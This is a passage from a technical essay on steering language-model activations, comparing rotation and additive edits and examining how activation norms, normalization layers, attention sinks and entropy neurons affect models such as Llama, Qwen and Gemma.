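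Aparin and Gaintseva suggest that this is why strong rotations damage a model's output. They think the norm may limit how much information an activation can hold, so that a strongly steered activation of fixed length has less capacity for context. Their hypothesis can't be the whole explanation, because the next block receives the same vector after either edit, with the same reduced share for context. Any benefit from the extra length therefore has to come through the residual stream. There, a later block's output of a given size would be 1.4 times as large relative to the rotated activation as it would be relative to the one produced by matched addition.

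The two-setting view doesn't require matched addition, and an engineer can choose a norm between the original and the one matched addition would give. Aparin and Gaintseva tried norm scales from 0.9 to 1.2. At a target score of 0.7, even 1.2 is well below the 1.40 that matched addition would give an activation whose score starts near zero. Matched addition also requires extreme norms at very high targets, about seven times the original for a score of 0.99, and no finite addition can reach a score of exactly 1. A rotation can reach 1, but doing so erases everything else in the activation.

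Advocates of strict norm preservation can reply that the second setting hardly matters for gentle edits, since the lengths differ by only 5% at a target score of 0.3. They can also object that it is one more thing to tune, and that Aparin and Gaintseva have no rule for choosing it on a new model. The pair's experiments also support part of the spherical view, because simple classifiers could detect the concepts from an activation's direction but not from its norm, and strict rotation did well on the steering tasks.

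They also tested whether the shortest rotation is the right one. When they moved the edited activation out of the plane containing the original activation and the behaviour direction, keeping its norm and concept score fixed, perplexity rose in almost every case. This supports staying in that plane, but matched addition stays in it too.

### Following curves in the data

Addition and rotation both fix the shape of the path in advance. In *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026) instead fit a curve to the model's activations and steer along it. The work comes from Goodfire, a company that studies neural network internals, and several universities.

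Their main example is the days of the week. They asked Llama 3.1 8B questions such as which day comes four days after Monday, and recorded its activations at layer 28. They averaged the activations for each correct answer and fitted a smooth curve through the seven resulting points. The days formed a loop in their usual order, with Sunday next to Monday.

The model's answers formed a similar loop. When the model favoured Friday, for example, it gave most of the remaining probability to Thursday and Saturday. Distances along the activation loop had a correlation of 0.99 with distances along the loop of answers, compared with 0.89 for straight-line distances between activations. The gap was wider for months of the year, where the correlations were 0.89 and 0.53.

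To steer from one day to another, they replaced the activation with 50 successive points, either along the loop or along a straight line between the two days' averages. Along the loop, probability moved from each day to the next. Along the straight line, it jumped between days that are not neighbours, and words that were not days sometimes became more likely than any single day.

Steering along the loop also kept the model's outputs closer to those it produces without steering, at an average distance of 0.34, compared with 0.93 along the straight line. Over four tasks, which also covered months, letters and ages, curved paths did better by an average factor of 2.8.

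This is because a straight line between two points on a circle passes inside it. If the seven days are evenly spaced around a circle, Monday and Thursday are 154° apart. The midpoint of the line between them is only 22% of the radius from the centre, where no day is much closer than any other.

Keeping the norm fixed would not solve this. Suppose the averages for the seven days all have norm 100 and lie on a circle of radius 30. Each average is then 30 units from the line that runs from the origin through the circle's centre. The midpoint of the straight path from Monday to Thursday is only about 7 units from that line, and so is the midpoint of the shortest rotation. The rotation therefore leaves the part of the sphere where the days are, even though it keeps the norm at 100.

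This example counts against straight lines and shortest arcs, but not against rotation in general. Rotating within the plane of the loop, as Angular Steering does within its own fixed plane, would follow the circle exactly. Yao and colleagues likewise treat the weekday circle as compatible with linear representation, as a two-dimensional feature instead of a one-dimensional one.

It is also unclear how much the result matters for refusal. The straight and curved paths start and end at the same activations, so they differ only in between. That difference matters less to someone who only wants to reach Thursday than to someone who wants to stop at Tuesday. Fitting a curve also requires several ordered steps. The usual refusal data provide only two averages, one for harmful prompts and one for harmless prompts, and the smoothest curve through two points is a straight line. Goodfire's *Steering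 Along Manifolds to Control Neural Networks*, a summary for a wider audience, accepts that straight-line steering works when the concept lies along a straight line.

Wurgaft and colleagues conclude more generally that steering is a matter of choosing how to measure distance between activations. The shortest path is a straight line if a step counts as the same length everywhere, but it bends to follow the data if steps count as longer in regions where the model's activations rarely fall.

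### Whether ordinary angles are the right measure

Park and colleagues raise a more basic problem for any method that uses angles. Training does not determine the angles between a model's final activations. If we multiply the second coordinate of every final activation by ten and divide the second coordinate of every output vector by ten, all the dot products stay the same, so the model gives every token the same probability as before. But an activation (10, 1), which was about 6° from the first axis, becomes (10, 10), which is 45° from it. Rotating by 30° would therefore be a different edit in each version of the model.

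Stretching the activation space affects addition less. The difference between two average activations stretches with the space, so adding that difference has the same effect as before. Rotation, ablation and concept scores all depend on which vectors are at right angles, and stretching can change that.

Park and colleagues propose choosing the angles by meaning. Concepts that can vary independently, such as whether a word is English or French and whether it refers to a man or a woman, should be at right angles. They assume that for a word picked at random from the vocabulary, knowing one such property reveals little about the other. This leads them to replace the ordinary dot product with what they call a causal inner product:

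⟨x, y⟩ = xᵀ Cov(γ)⁻¹ y

In this formula, γ is a token's output vector, not a target score, and Cov(γ) is the covariance matrix of these vectors over the whole vocabulary. Using the formula is equivalent to whitening the space, which means rescaling it until the output vectors vary equally in every direction, and then measuring ordinary angles. More than one formula meets the requirement about independent concepts, and Park and colleagues chose this one partly for simplicity.

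They tested it on 27 concepts in LLaMA-2 7B and found that most pairs were nearly at right angles. The exceptions were mainly related concepts, such as different verb forms. *Incorporating Hierarchical Semantics in Sparse Autoencoder Architectures* (2025) provides some independent support for rescaling. It reports that an attempt to break output vectors down into interpretable features produced nothing coherent without whitening.

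However, the near-right angles may not mean much. Golechha, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025), in *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models*, found them practically everywhere, including where they should not appear under the theory. Unrelated vectors in thousands of dimensions are nearly at right angles anyway, and whitening can push them closer to right angles.

The spherical side also has a good reply based on RMSNorm. The stretching argument applies to the final activation, after the last normalization. In the residual stream, RMSNorm divides by the ordinary Euclidean length, so stretching one coordinate would change its output in a way that adjusting the weights could not, in general, undo. The weights can compensate only for rotating the whole space and multiplying every activation by the same number. According to Yao and colleagues' classification, cosines survive these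 changes but absolute norms don't. The architecture therefore gives Euclidean angles in the residual stream a definite meaning. The norm scale also survives, because it is a ratio of two norms.

Training may also favour ordinary angles. *On the Origins of Linear Representations in Large Language Models* (2024) argues that gradient descent, the standard training procedure, can push the representations of independent concepts toward Euclidean right angles, even though the training objective doesn't require it.

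Even so, a 10° turn could be harmless in one direction and damaging in another, because the learned gains and weights applied after normalization amplify some directions much more than others. The causal inner product can't identify the damaging turns at the layers where engineers steer, because Park and colleagues derived it only for the last layer. COAST's penalty is a more direct attempt because it is computed from activations at the steered layer, but it has produced only small improvements so far.

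## Does the network ignore the norm?

Each block ignores the norm of the activation it receives, but the network as a whole doesn't. The model adds the block's output to the unnormalized activation, and how far this turns the activation depends on its norm.

Theoretical work on transformers often blurs the distinction between normalized and unnormalized activations. Molina (2023), in *Traveling Words*, describes each token as a particle moving on a sphere, although the paper's equations add every update to the unnormalized activation. Burger, Kabri and colleagues (2025), in *Analysis of mean-field models arising from self-attention dynamics in transformer architectures*, prove results for a simplified transformer that projects each token back onto a sphere after every update, a step that Llama and similar models don't have.

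### What a block receives and what it changes

The claim about single blocks is almost exactly true. The only exception is the constant in RMSNorm, which matters only for very small activations. In Llama-3-8B the constant is 0.00001. It shortens the normalized vector by about 0.01% at the model's average activation norm of 12.1, and would shorten it by about 11% for an activation thirty times smaller.

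To see why the claim fails for the network, write an activation as ru, where r is its norm and u its direction. Hold the other tokens fixed and call the next block's output f(u), since it depends only on direction. The new activation is

h′ = ru + f(u)

and it points the same way as u + f(u)/r. The norm has disappeared from the block's input but comes back as a divisor of its output.

The same reasoning covers all the remaining blocks at once. Suppose an edit multiplies one token's activation by k. Every later RMSNorm would give the same output if that token's activation were divided by k at each later layer. This division restores the original activation but also divides each later block's output by k. Making an activation 50% longer is therefore equivalent to leaving it alone and cutting every later block's output for that token by a third.

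*How Do Transformers Learn to Represent Symmetries?* (2026) shows the difference in small trained models. A model with two normalized attention layers and no residual stream easily became insensitive to the scale of its input. Its only remaining error came from a bias term in the input projection. In a full transformer, the residual stream added further error. Training partly compensated by making the attention outputs longer than the activations already in the stream, which reduced the influence of those activations on the sum.

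### Longer activations are harder to overwrite

Suppose a block's output has length 20 and is at right angles to the current activation. The angle it turns the activation has a tangent of 20/r:

| Norm of the activation | Angle the update turns it |
| --- | --- |
| 50 | 21.8° |
| 100 | 11.3° |
| 150 | 7.6° |

The norm thus sets how easily later layers can overwrite what a token's activation carries. Figliolia and Millidge (2026), in *Scaling Adaptive Depth with Norm-Agnostic Residual Networks*, add that a block can't correct for this because normalization has removed the norm from its input. Training can only fit the size of the block's output to the typical norm at that layer, so the update turns unusually long activations too little and unusually short ones too much.

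This gives advocates of rotation a better argument than the claim that only direction matters. Length matters, but later blocks have no information about it, and training fitted their outputs to ordinary lengths. The mismatch between outputs and length may be small in unedited models, since *Geometric and Behavioral Stratification in Transformer Residual Streams* (2026) reports that norms vary little within a layer, but a strong additive edit can create a larger one.

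But extra length also makes the edit harder for later blocks to undo. Suppose an engineer steers an activation with norm 100, at right angles to the behaviour direction s, to a concept score of 0.7. Rotation leaves the norm at 100, while matched addition raises it to 140. If later blocks then add a total of −60s, the rotated activation's score falls to 0.14, while the lengthened activation's score falls only to 0.36. The extra length also weakens useful updates, such as those that bring in context from earlier words. Whether it helps on balance depends on how much of the later blocks' work the engineer wants to keep.

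In *Directional Textual Inversion for Personalized Text-to-Image Generation*, Kim, Park and colleagues (2025) studied a case where large norms clearly made an image generator worse at following prompts. Textual inversion teaches the generator a new word, such as the name of someone's dog, by training an embedding for it. The trained embeddings often had norms above 20, compared with about 0.4 for ordinary words. Asked for a painting of the dog in a Santa hat, the generator might draw the dog but leave out the hat.

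Kim and colleagues prove a bound on how far later blocks can turn such an activation. If its starting norm is R and the largest possible outputs of all the blocks add up to S, with S smaller than R, then the total turn is at most

90° × S / (R − S)

For example, if R is 1,000 and S is 100, the blocks can't turn the activation by more than 10° in total. As R grows, the most they can turn it approaches zero.

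They also found that each block in a real text encoder turned the overlong embeddings by 21.33° on average, compared with 33.52° for embeddings trained at a normal length. The overlong embeddings turned less, as predicted, but the difference is modest given that they were about fifty times longer than normal. The two sets of embeddings also came from different training methods, so they differed in direction as well as length. Steering usually changes norms by far less than a factor of fifty, so I expect partial resistance to later updates, not freezing.

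### Other tokens and the last layer

Attention moves information between tokens, but it takes normalized activations as input. If an edit lengthens one token's activation without changing its direction, the next attention block passes exactly the same information from that token to the others. The edit can still affect the other tokens indirectly a few layers later, because the lengthened activation will by then have changed direction less than it otherwise would.

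Racioppo (2026), in *The Transformer as a Polar State Estimator*, regards standard attention as wasting information because it discards the length of each token's vector when it compares tokens. In that theory, each token is a noisy reading of a shared direction, and noise of a fixed size disturbs a long reading less than a short one, so length indicates how reliable the reading is. Racioppo proposes an architecture that restores this signal.

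After the last block, changing an activation's norm has essentially no effect on the output, because no later block adds to the activation and the final RMSNorm removes its length before the model scores the next token. Rotation and matched addition to the same concept score should then give identical next-token probabilities, apart from rounding and the tiny constant in RMSNorm. An experiment that finds a larger gap probably has a bug or has compared edits with different angles.

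At earlier layers the gap should depend on how much the remaining blocks add. Suppose again that matched addition leaves the activation 1.4 times as long as rotation does, and that the later outputs sum to the same vector in both cases, at right angles to the edited activation:

| Length of the later outputs' sum, relative to the rotated activation | Later turn after rotation | Later turn after matched addition | Gap |
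| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 63.4° | 55.0° | 8.4° |
| 1 | 45.0° | 35.5° | 9.5° |
| 0.5 | 26.6° | 19.7° | 6.9° |
| 0.1 | 5.7° | 4.1° | 1.6° |
| 0 | 0° | 0° | 0° |

So the difference between the two methods should shrink toward zero as engineers apply the edit at later layers. It may not be largest at the first layer, because later blocks can add enough to overwrite most of either edit. This calculation also ignores how real blocks respond to the diverging directions. The firm prediction is that the difference disappears at the end, and engineers can check this by repeating a matched comparison at several depths.

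### The shape of normalized activations

If g_i is the learned gain for coordinate i, RMSNorm's output y satisfies

(y₁/g₁)² + … + (y_d/g_d)² = d

This is an ellipsoid centred on the origin that extends |g_i|√d along axis i. With the earlier example's gains of 1 and 0.5, it is an ellipse that reaches 1.41 along one axis and 0.71 along the other.

Whether the normalized activations lie on an ellipsoid or a sphere depends partly on whether the gains are counted as part of the norm or part of attention. Attention begins by multiplying its input by weight matrices, and the gains can be combined with those matrices. *How Smooth Is Attention?* (Castin, Ablin and Peyré, 2024) uses this to show that RMSNorm followed by attention is equivalent to projecting each activation onto the unit sphere and applying attention with different weights. An engineer who edits the residual stream can therefore think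 of each block as receiving a point on a sphere, but one who edits the normalized copy, as in Angular Steering, has to account for the ellipsoid.

LayerNorm, which GPT-2 and other older models use, also subtracts the mean of the coordinates. Gupta and colleagues show that this removes the activation's component along the all-ones vector. The normalized activation then lies on a sphere with one dimension fewer. The gains again stretch the sphere into an ellipsoid, and a learned bias moves its centre away from the origin.

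Normalized activations in a LayerNorm model therefore do not vary at all along one direction. Shirodkar and Narayanan (2026), in *Algebraic Dead Directions in LayerNorm Transformers*, compute this direction by taking the reciprocal of each gain and scaling the resulting vector to length 1. In each of nine LayerNorm models with random initial weights, the cosine between this vector and the direction of least variance measured after the final normalization was at least 0.9999. Five RMSNorm models had no such direction, as the theory predicts.

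For steering, this means that LayerNorm models ignore length along the all-ones vector. An engineer could add any multiple of that vector to the residual stream, making the activation much longer, and every LayerNorm, including the last, would remove it. The norm that affects overwriting in these models is the norm after subtracting the mean. Gupta and colleagues found that trained models' activations have almost no component along the all-ones vector on average, so the distinction rarely matters in practice. This was true even of the Llama models, whose RMSNorm doesn't remove that component.

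### Normalizing the output of a block

Gemma 2 normalizes each block's output as well as its input, a design that researchers call sandwich norm or Peri-Norm. The update becomes

h′ = h + RMSNorm(f(RMSNorm(h)))

where each RMSNorm has its own gains. The second one fixes the length of the output, apart from the stretching by its gains. A block can no longer write a long update for one token and a short one for another, except by pointing the output toward coordinates with larger or smaller gains.

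This doesn't make the network ignore the norm, because the sum still contains the unnormalized h, so an update still turns a long activation less than a short one. But the effect is easier to predict, because the length of the update varies much less.

Figliolia and Millidge argue that output normalization can also make the residual stream grow quickly. Training usually includes weight decay, a penalty on large weights, but developers tend to exempt the gains from it. Later layers can then learn large gains and add long vectors to the stream. If they do, they will overwrite more of an edit made at an early layer, however the engineer made it.

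The original 2017 transformer normalizes the sum of each block's input and output after the block, and the next block doesn't normalize its input first. That next block therefore receives any extra length an edit adds, though the extra length lasts only until the next normalization. The spherical argument depends on where a model normalizes, so it has to be checked for each architecture.

### Neurons that regulate confidence

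Some models make use of the final division by the norm. Stolfo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models*, studied entropy neurons, a few units in the last feed-forward block that change how confident a prediction is while mostly leaving the top choice alone. (Entropy measures how evenly the model spreads probability over possible next tokens.)

A language model scores the next token using a table of output vectors called the unembedding matrix. Stolfo and colleagues found that in GPT-2 Small, about a dozen of the activation's 768 dimensions have almost no direct effect on those scores. Entropy neurons write almost entirely into these directions. This lengthens the activation without directly favouring any token, and the final normalization then shrinks the components in all other directions.

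Suppose the final activation has norm 100 and a neuron adds 75 in a perpendicular direction that the unembedding ignores. The norm rises to 125, so after normalization the original content is 80% as large as before. The ranking of tokens stays the same, but if the top token led the runner-up by 5 in log-odds, it now leads by 4, which makes it about 55 times as likely as the runner-up instead of about 148 times.

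To test this mechanism, Stolfo and colleagues replaced each neuron's activity with its average and measured the change in the model's loss over 25,600 tokens of web text, then repeated the test with LayerNorm's divisor held constant. Holding the divisor constant made no significant difference for 100 randomly chosen neurons but a large difference for six entropy neurons, in some cases leaving only a small fraction of the effect. They found similar neurons in Pythia, Phi-2, Gemma 2B and also LLaMA2 7B, which uses RMSNorm.

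The neurons seem to guard against confident mistakes. When GPT-2 Small processed a random passage twice in a row, it gave its predictions very high probabilities the second time. Preventing one entropy neuron from rising above its earlier average activity reduced the entropy of those predictions by up to 70%, so the neuron had been lowering the model's confidence.

Entropy neurons have unusually large output weights in GPT-2, but *Context Copying Modulation* (2025) found that in Llama-3-8B their output weights are smaller than those of other neurons. *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (2025) found largely the same entropy neurons before and after the training that turns a base model into an assistant, so these neurons don't explain why the two differ in confidence. The ignored directions may still affect predictions, as *The Smallest Singular Directions of the Unembedding Matter Disproportionately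 for Next-Token Prediction* (2026) argues.

These neurons show that models use division by the norm, not that length carries information past the final normalization. Adding a vector of norm 75 at right angles to an activation of norm 100 raises the norm to 125 and turns the activation by 37°, but the final normalization passes on only the turn. If the neuron had instead multiplied the whole activation by 1.25, the prediction would not have changed.

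The same mechanism affects steering. If an engineer steers the final activation to a score of 0.7 along a direction that the unembedding matrix ignores, normalization shrinks the rest of the activation to 71% of its size, and a lead of 5 in log-odds falls to about 3.6. Rotation and matched addition have the same effect. A steered model may therefore become less certain for reasons unrelated to the behaviour, and keeping the norm fixed would not prevent this.

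### Models without LayerNorm

In *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025) tested whether language models need to divide by each token's norm. They removed this step from all four sizes of GPT-2, from 124 million to 1.5 billion parameters, by replacing LayerNorm's divisor, which differs for every token, with a fixed average. Replacing every divisor at once broke the models, so they removed one normalization at a time and trained the model briefly after each removal.

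The resulting models worked nearly as well as the originals. On a filtered set of varied text, their loss was 0.03 to 0.10 higher than the best comparison model's, so their perplexity was about 3% to 10% higher. More training didn't close the gap. The largest model failed badly on a handful of sequences that the filter had excluded, which contained unusual characters.

Blocks in these models without LayerNorm receive the norm of an activation, and the models adapted by making norms more alike. In ordinary GPT-2 Medium, the norm of the first token in a text jumps from about 500 to 3,600 at an early layer. Without LayerNorm, it stays between about 300 and 500. Baroni and colleagues added a training penalty on uneven norms, but they saw the same change in runs without the penalty.

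The first token also drew less attention from other tokens, though this change was smaller than the drop in its norm. The share of attention heads that gave it at least 30% of their attention fell from 55% in the original model to 45% in the version without LayerNorm.

The models also became overconfident. In GPT-2 Medium, the average entropy of predictions fell from 2.86 to 2.53. Replacing the activity of its three main entropy neurons with an average raised the original model's loss but had no effect on the modified model's, as expected if those neurons work through LayerNorm's divisor. Baroni and colleagues think the disabled entropy neurons explain only part of the overconfidence.

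These results give the spherical view mixed support. A model can predict text well when its token activations have similar lengths, which suggests that it needs little of the information in large length differences. But a model that no longer divides by length also loses some control over its confidence. The experiments cover only GPT-2, and retraining changed the models. They show what a transformer can do without normalization, but don't establish how an unmodified Llama model behaves with it.

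### Transformers built to stay on a sphere

Some researchers have designed models whose activations lie exactly on a sphere. In *nGPT* (2024), every activation has length 1, as do the vectors that make up the weight matrices. Each block computes another point on the sphere, and the model moves the activation part of the way toward that point, by a learned amount, then rescales it to length 1. *nGPT* reports reaching the same accuracy as an ordinary transformer in 4 to 20 times fewer training steps. *Training nGPT* (2026) extends the method to larger hybrid models that combine attention with Mamba-2, a different way of processing sequences.

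In such a model an engineer has no second setting to choose, because any activation of another length is one the model never produces.

*Sphere Retraction Normalizations* (Zhang, Su and colleagues, 2026) compares several ways of keeping activations on a sphere. Each removes the part of a block's output that points along the current activation, then uses the remainder to turn the activation without changing its length. The methods differ in how the size of the remainder determines the angle. GeoNorm, an existing method, makes the angle proportional to the remainder's length relative to the activation, while one of the paper's alternatives adds the remainder to the activation and rescales the sum. With a step size of 1, the two methods turn the activation by 11.5° and 11.3° when the remainder is a fifth as long as the activation, and by 57° and 45° when it is equally long.

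Adding the update and rescaling produced the lowest training and validation losses on the medium and large test models. So even in networks designed around a sphere, following an arc in proportion to the update was not the best rule. The models were small, with at most 36 layers and 6.55 billion tokens of training text.

Figliolia and Millidge's own design, NAG, keeps directions on a sphere but doesn't discard the norm. Their simplest version multiplied each block's output by the activation's current norm, so that a given output would turn a long activation as much as a short one. This made training unstable, because the part of the output that pointed along the activation made the norm grow exponentially from layer to layer. The final version removes that part and controls the length of the rest. It tracks the norm as a separate number, which no block receives, and uses it only at the end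 to set how sharply the model favours its top choices.

They trained NAG and ordinary transformers of five depths on 50 billion tokens each, keeping the number of parameters the same. NAG had a lower loss at every depth, with the largest gains in the deepest models. On HellaSwag, a test of choosing sensible sentence endings, the 18-layer NAG model scored 51.7% and the ordinary one 50.8%. With 40 layers, the scores were 53.4% and 51.5%.

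If ordinary transformers already ignored the norm, separating it from direction in this way should have made little difference. The improvement suggests that length does affect later updates, and that this is mostly an unhelpful side effect of adding vectors. That lends some support to controlling length, but the later layers of a Llama or Qwen model learned to work with the effect, unlike NAG, which was trained without it from the start.

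## Do activations lie near a sphere, and does their length carry information?

An ordinary transformer doesn't force the activations in its residual stream to have the same length, or norm, so researchers have to measure how close to a sphere they lie. They usually use the coefficient of variation, which is the standard deviation of the norms divided by their average. It is zero for points on a sphere centred on the origin. If the norms average 100 and follow a bell curve, a coefficient of 10% means that about two thirds of them fall between 90 and 110.

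Aparin and Gaintseva measured this variation in seven Llama, Qwen and Gemma models, using ten collections of text that included news, scientific papers, questions and code. In the middle layers of the Llama and Qwen models, the norm at the last token of the prompt typically varied by 10–15%. It varied least after the last block, which is also where length stops affecting the output. Five of the models gave these averages at three-quarters depth, the layer that the pair steered:

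| Model | Last prompt token | All prompt tokens | Generated tokens |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 8.0% | 140% | 12.5% |
| Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct | 8.8% | 150% | 15.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B (base) | 8.8% | 126% | 89.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 7.2% | 479% | 11.0% |
| Gemma-2-9B-it | 52.7% | 100% | 21.1% |

How much norms vary also depends on the kind of text. At the last prompt token, norms in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct varied by 5.2% on biomedical questions and 13.2% on news articles. In Gemma, the variation ranged from 17% to 88%. Aparin and Gaintseva suspect that Gemma varies so much because it also normalizes the output of each block.

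Architecture can't be the whole reason, because *Geometric and Behavioral Stratification in Transformer Residual Streams* reports thin shells in two other Gemma models. Norms varied by 3.6% in the 2B model and 2.7% in the 27B model, and by 2.3% to 3.2% in five Llama, Mistral and Qwen models. But that test used only 40 similar prompts per model, so norms in a model that receives all kinds of text will probably vary by amounts closer to Aparin and Gaintseva's figures.

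High-dimensional vectors can have nearly equal norms without any normalization, so a thin shell isn't good evidence that normalization keeps activations on a sphere. The squared norm is a sum of thousands of terms, and if the coordinates are independent Gaussian noise, the fluctuations in those terms mostly cancel. The norm then varies by about 1/√(2d) of its mean, or 1.1% in 4,096 dimensions. Norms in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct vary by 8%, seven times as much, so by this measure its activations are less spherical than noise. Gaussian noise would vary by 8% in about 78 dimensions.

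Activations in Llama and Qwen are better described as lying in a fairly thick shell than on a sphere. Norm-preserving steering is compatible with this because it keeps each activation's length unchanged rather than moving all activations to a common radius.

### Attention sinks and massive activations

A few extreme tokens can account for the variation in norm across all prompt tokens. If one token in every hundred has a norm 100 times as large as the rest, the coefficient of variation is 495%, close to the 479% in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. In the Llama and Qwen models, the main outlier was the first token of the prompt.

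Such a token's activation is long because a few of its coordinates have enormous values, called massive activations. According to *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (2026), these often exceed typical values by several orders of magnitude and appear only in intermediate layers. *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026) found that they emerge abruptly in one layer and then keep a stable direction. *Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models* (2026) found that they are triggered by a single coordinate in the input to one feed-forward block. When that coordinate is extreme enough, the block adds the massive values to the residual stream, which carries them through the middle layers.

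Tokens with massive activations are often also attention sinks, which later tokens attend to heavily even though the sinks carry little meaning. *Massive Activations in Hybrid Linear Attention Large Language Models* (2026) found sinks most often at the first token, but also at commas, full stops, line breaks and words such as "the" and "of". A common explanation is that an attention head's weights must add up to one, so when no token is useful to the head, the weight goes to tokens that have little effect on its output.

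Massive activations make a token suitable for this. RMSNorm divides by a length that comes almost entirely from a few coordinates, which shrinks all the others to nearly zero, so the next block receives almost the same vector whatever the text is about. The block responds to that constant direction, and *Attention Sinks Induce Gradient Sinks* (2026) accordingly attributes only a limited direct role in the block's computation to the huge norm. The norm probably helps keep the direction constant, because the vector is so long that later updates barely change its direction.

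In steering, adding a vector of length 50 to a sink with norm 10,000 turns it by only 0.3°. Rotating the same sink by 25° would move it more than 4,000 units and change the direction that attention heads rely on. Advocates of rotation criticize addition with a fixed α for turning some activations less than others, but this protects the sinks. Matched addition doesn't protect them, because it turns every token to the same concept score. An engineer who applies rotation or matched addition to a whole prompt should at least leave out the first token.

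### One strength for every layer and token

Norms also grow with depth, though not evenly. Zhang, Ding and colleagues (2026) found in *The Tell-Tale Norm* that norms in Qwen3 models stayed fairly low and stable through about the first three-quarters of the layers, then rose sharply. Using the same α at every layer would therefore have much less effect in the last quarter.

Within one layer the problem is milder, at least for generated tokens. Suppose the average norm is 100 and an engineer adds a vector of length 50 at right angles to each activation. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, where the standard deviation of the norm is 12.5% of the average, activations one standard deviation above and below the average would get concept scores of 0.41 and 0.50. At Gemma's last prompt token, where the standard deviation is 53%, the scores would be 0.31 and 0.73.

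When Aparin and Gaintseva tuned methods to the same average concept score, the α needed for addition differed greatly between models, and they had to search a much wider range for Gemma. The angle needed for rotation varied less. That is a practical advantage of angles, but an engineer can get much of it with addition by setting α as a fraction of the typical norm at each layer.

### Can a classifier detect a concept from the norm?

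The second question is whether length carries information. Aparin and Gaintseva tested this by training separate linear probes on the raw activation, on the activation divided by its norm, and on the norm alone. The labels covered truthfulness, toxicity and, in two datasets, sentiment. For Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct the accuracies were:

| Dataset | Raw activation | Direction only | Norm only |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
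| TruthfulQA (truthfulness) | 81.6% | 81.1% | 53.8% |
| SST-2 (sentiment) | 92.5% | 92.4% | 53.4% |
| IMDB (sentiment) | 88.5% | 88.4% | 47.9% |
| CivilComments (toxicity) | 84.0% | 83.9% | 53.1% |

The other six models gave similar results. Removing the norm changed accuracy by less than one percentage point in every case, and probes trained on the norm alone scored between 45% and 58%, where guessing would give about 50%. This was true even of Gemma, so a model's norms can vary a great deal without tracking these concepts.

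The norm-only probes are the more informative half of the experiment, because a linear probe can't compute a norm from raw coordinates and would probably have missed a signal in the length. But a norm-only probe can only pick a cut-off, so it would miss a concept that goes with both unusually large and unusually small norms. On TruthfulQA, the norm-only probes scored above 50% in all seven models, averaging 54%, which may be a weak signal.

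You et al. found that in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the average activation norm at the last token differed by less than 1% between true and false answers at every layer. They conclude that the signal for truthfulness must lie in the activations' direction.

Whether a 1% difference in norm is negligible depends on how much norms vary among answers of the same kind. Aparin and Gaintseva measured a 6.0% spread in this model's norms across TruthfulQA prompts. If answers vary by a similar amount and their norms follow bell curves, the best cut-off would classify 53% of answers correctly. That is close to the 53.8% their probe achieved, so both studies indicate that the norm carries almost no information about whether an answer is true.

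Direction also responds much more than length to small changes in the text. *Latent Undertow* (2026) replaced a letter in a word with one next to it on the keyboard. This rotated the activation at that word by 43° to 56° on average, depending on the layer, but barely changed its length.

### Disturbing the norm

None of this shows that an engineer can safely change the norm, which still affects how far later blocks turn the activation.

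In *Disentangling Direction and Magnitude in Transformer Representations*, Vardhan and Teja (2026) tested the effects of changing an activation's length and direction separately. They worked mainly with Pythia-410M, a small older model that uses LayerNorm, and edited every token's activation at each of eight middle layers. One edit lengthened or shortened the activation, and the other rotated it in a random direction by enough to move it the same distance. For an activation of norm 20, a distance of 5 means changing the length by 25% or rotating by 14°.

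At that distance, rotating the activations raised the model's loss by 3.76, which took its perplexity from 61 to about 2,600. Changing their lengths raised the loss by 0.70, which took perplexity to about 120. But changing lengths did more harm on a grammar test, in which the model had to prefer "the dogs run" to "the dogs runs". Length changes lowered accuracy from 89.5% to 69.1%, while rotation lowered it only to 87.9%.

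The norm by itself carried little information about grammar, even though it mattered for grammatical performance. A probe identified a word's part of speech with 81.6% accuracy from the direction of its activation and 29.7% from the norm, compared with 16.7% for guessing.

Vardhan and Teja suggest that the norm encodes how deeply a word is nested in its sentence. They found a correlation of only 0.14, which accounts for about 2% of the variation in norms, so this explanation is weak. It is also strange that a model whose perplexity had risen to 2,600 could still do so well on grammar.

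Their results also changed with the architecture. In TinyLlama-1.1B, which uses RMSNorm as current Llama and Qwen models do, small changes in length raised the loss about five times as much as rotations of the same size, the opposite of the Pythia result. The experiments support the claim that changing an activation's length can do damage, but they don't establish whether the models that engineers usually steer are more sensitive to changes in length or in direction.

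### What norms do predict

Aparin and Gaintseva tested probes for truthfulness, sentiment and toxicity, but not for refusal, deception or uncertainty. There are signs that the norm does carry information about uncertainty.

One comes from research on hallucination. In *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?*, Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025) had Llama-3-8B complete 12,293 factual statements and sorted its errors into two groups. Some errors came from a strong but misleading association. For example, a model may give Barack Obama's birthplace as Chicago because the two names often appear together. Others were closer to blind guesses, such as a birthplace for someone the model has no information about.

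They then compared norms at the tokens that name the person or thing in question. In layers 10 to 15, the average norm was about 5% lower for blind guesses than for correct answers. For errors based on an association, it was about the same as for correct answers.

Familiarity probably explains this. Cheang and colleagues cite earlier work in which names that appeared more often in training had larger norms. Using Wikipedia page views as a rough measure of how often each name appeared, they found that blind guesses made up 94% of the answers about the least-viewed subjects and 34% of those about the most-viewed. The norm therefore seems to track whether the model has stored much about a name. That fits with You and colleagues' finding, because a model can be wrong about familiar subjects too.

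Activation length is also linked to confidence. Zhang and colleagues found that in the last quarter of layers, longer activations went with higher entropy, and so with less confident predictions. The correlations ranged from 0.52 to 0.67 in three Qwen3 models and Llama3-8B. Entropy neurons, which lower a model's confidence by lengthening the final activation, could partly explain this, although they act mainly in the last block.

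Zhang and colleagues go further and treat the norm as a measure of how intensely a model is reasoning. Norms were higher when Qwen3 models worked through a problem step by step than when they answered at once. The researchers then shrank unusually long activations in the last quarter of layers to a tenth of their length. Scores on reasoning benchmarks fell far more than when they shrank activations at the same share of randomly chosen tokens.

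This shows that tokens with large activation norms are important, but not that the model uses activation length as a signal. Shrinking an activation tenfold makes every later update ten times as large relative to it, so those updates largely overwrite the information it held. If important tokens tend to have large norms, overwriting them will do more harm than overwriting random tokens.

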